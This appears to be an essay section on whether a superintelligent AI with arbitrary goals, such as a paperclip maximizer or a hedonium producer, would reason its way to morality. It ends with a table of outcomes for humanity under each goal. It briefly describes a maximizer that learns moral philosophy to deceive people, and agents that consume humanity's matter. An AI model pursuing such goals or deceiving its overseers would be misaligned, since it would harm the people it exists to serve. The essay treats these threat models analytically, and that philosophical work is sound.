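### Finding moral truths by reason

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, have another argument, which doesn't depend on pleasure:

1. Some things are worth pursuing, whatever anyone happens to want.
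2. A mind able to discover the truths of mathematics, which nobody can see or touch, could discover what is worth pursuing too.
3. A fully rational mind pursues what it knows to be worth pursuing.

If all three premises are true, a rational superintelligence would stop making paperclips. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds something like this plausible. He points out that the paperclip maximizer in the usual story masters human moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. He grants that this could happen but denies that it is obvious.

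Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt the second premise. He thinks learning facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out general relativity. He thinks morality has no simple core, so an AI that had solved many moral problems could still get the next one badly wrong.

Even some moral realists reject the second premise. One replied to a defender of the argument that false views about what is possible or necessary may turn out to contain contradictions, but false moral views don't seem to. He compared all possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centers, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning moves a mind toward a nearby center, but nothing distinguishes the true center from the others, so most starting points never lead to it. If he is right, two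 flawless reasoners could disagree about morality forever, even though moral truth exists.

The usual defense of the third premise is a case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad as it would on any other day. Defenders of the argument say that this man is irrational and that enough reflection would cure him, so reason can correct what someone wants.

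But the man already knows how much Tuesday's pain will hurt and that calendars are a human convention, so learning more about the world wouldn't help him. If reflection did change his mind, it might be because he already cares about pain on the other six days and comes to see Tuesday as an arbitrary exception. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care about pain on any day, so it has no such concern for reflection to extend.

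The realist can answer that real intelligence includes recognizing what matters, as well as finding the means to it. On this view, a mind that knew everything and still made paperclips would be like a brilliant scientist who rejected evolution. This criticism may be fair, but it wouldn't stop the machine from making paperclips. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible both in theory, as with AIXI, and physically. AIXI's formula has no step in which a moral truth could change the agent's actions. To show that every mind with a deep understanding of the world would become moral, a realist would have to explain what prevents anyone from building a practical machine that works the same way.

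### A universe of hedonium

If some version of these arguments succeeded, the best-known outcome would be hedonium, which Pearce calls utilitronium. Ngo compared this matter arranged for pleasure to squiggles, but unlike squiggles, it would experience great pleasure.

Utilitarians disagree about whether to fill the universe with hedonium. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure over pain, seem committed to doing so. Pearce thinks most preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy the preferences of existing beings, would be indifferent, as would negative utilitarians like him, who mainly want to prevent suffering. He suggests a compromise in which probes fill distant space with hedonium and leave our part of the universe to the beings who live there. Still, he says he might regard classical utilitarian AI researchers as a severe risk to human existence if he expected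 an AI to improve itself rapidly.

A rough calculation shows why a classical utilitarian AI wouldn't keep to the compromise. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, enough to run almost 10¹⁶ brains, or about a million for every person alive. Even if the AI wasted 99% of the energy, a person would be worth keeping only if they produced more pleasure than 10,000 brains designed for bliss.

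Most people would find this outcome terrible, because it contains almost nothing on Frankena's list except pleasure. Yudkowsky read Pearce as a teenager and for years thought he had a duty to become as happy as possible. Once he decided that no such duty existed, he realized he didn't want to be extremely happy all the time. A committed hedonist would say he was wrong about what is good for him.

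An AI trying to make hedonium could also easily make the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagines someone asking an AI to produce worthwhile happiness. The AI first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center. A hedonist could be satisfied with the brain, but the programs may feel nothing. An AI that had never felt anything might find it hard to tell the difference. If it chose the programs and they felt nothing, the universe would contain no more happiness than one full of paperclips.

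### Understanding and beauty without people

A future without humans might also be valuable. In his essay on selection pressure, lumpenspace concedes that the exact morals of twenty-first-century humans are fragile. But he denies that the universe would be worthless without them, because other minds might produce richer thought, understanding and beauty. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* similarly wrote that a paperclip maximizer that mastered nanotechnology, fusion and space travel could hardly be dull.

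Yudkowsky agrees that minds very unlike ours could have great worth, but disagrees about how likely they are to arise if nobody aims for them. A paperclip maximizer would do science only as a means to making paperclips, and would eventually stop. If competition favored agents that wanted intelligence for its own sake, they might never stop doing science. But lumpenspace gives no reason to think they would also care about beauty or be conscious. Such a machine might find an elegant proof without enjoying it as a human scientist would.

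Yudkowsky's fiction suggests that human morals aren't the only source of worth. A reader pointed out that in his story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet two alien species that inherited nothing from human morality. One of them eats its own children, and the humans want to save those children, so they don't regard the aliens as worthless. However, both species evolved and have feelings, as Yudkowsky expects of most evolved aliens. The story therefore gives more reason to hope for something of worth from distant civilizations than from an AI whose goals have drifted toward something simple.

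The table compares the main proposed endpoints, assuming an agent pursues each as its only final goal. "Argued" means someone has given reasons for the claim, though the claim may still be wrong.

| Endpoint | Would humans survive? | Would anything humans value remain? |
|---|---|---|
| A molecular pattern | No, because the agent could use our atoms (argued) | No, even on a broad view of what has worth (argued) |
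| A physical quantity | Probably not, since humans aren't the best solution to any known physics problem (argued by Tegmark) | Nothing at maximum entropy (argued); perhaps something if the quantity were consciousness (asserted) |
| Knowledge | Yes, because we are interesting (little more than asserted by Musk); no, because other uses of our matter would teach the agent more (argued) | Discovery (argued), but somebody to enjoy it only if the agent is conscious (asserted) |
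| Intelligence | Land and lumpenspace give no reason to expect it | Understanding (argued); beauty (asserted) |
| Pleasure | Not in our present form (argued) | Pleasure, if the agent is right about which matter can feel it (argued), but little else |

Any of these agents could spare humanity while giving up very little, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. An agent with even a slight concern for living people might therefore leave them their planet and use everything else, but none of the five goals includes that concern.
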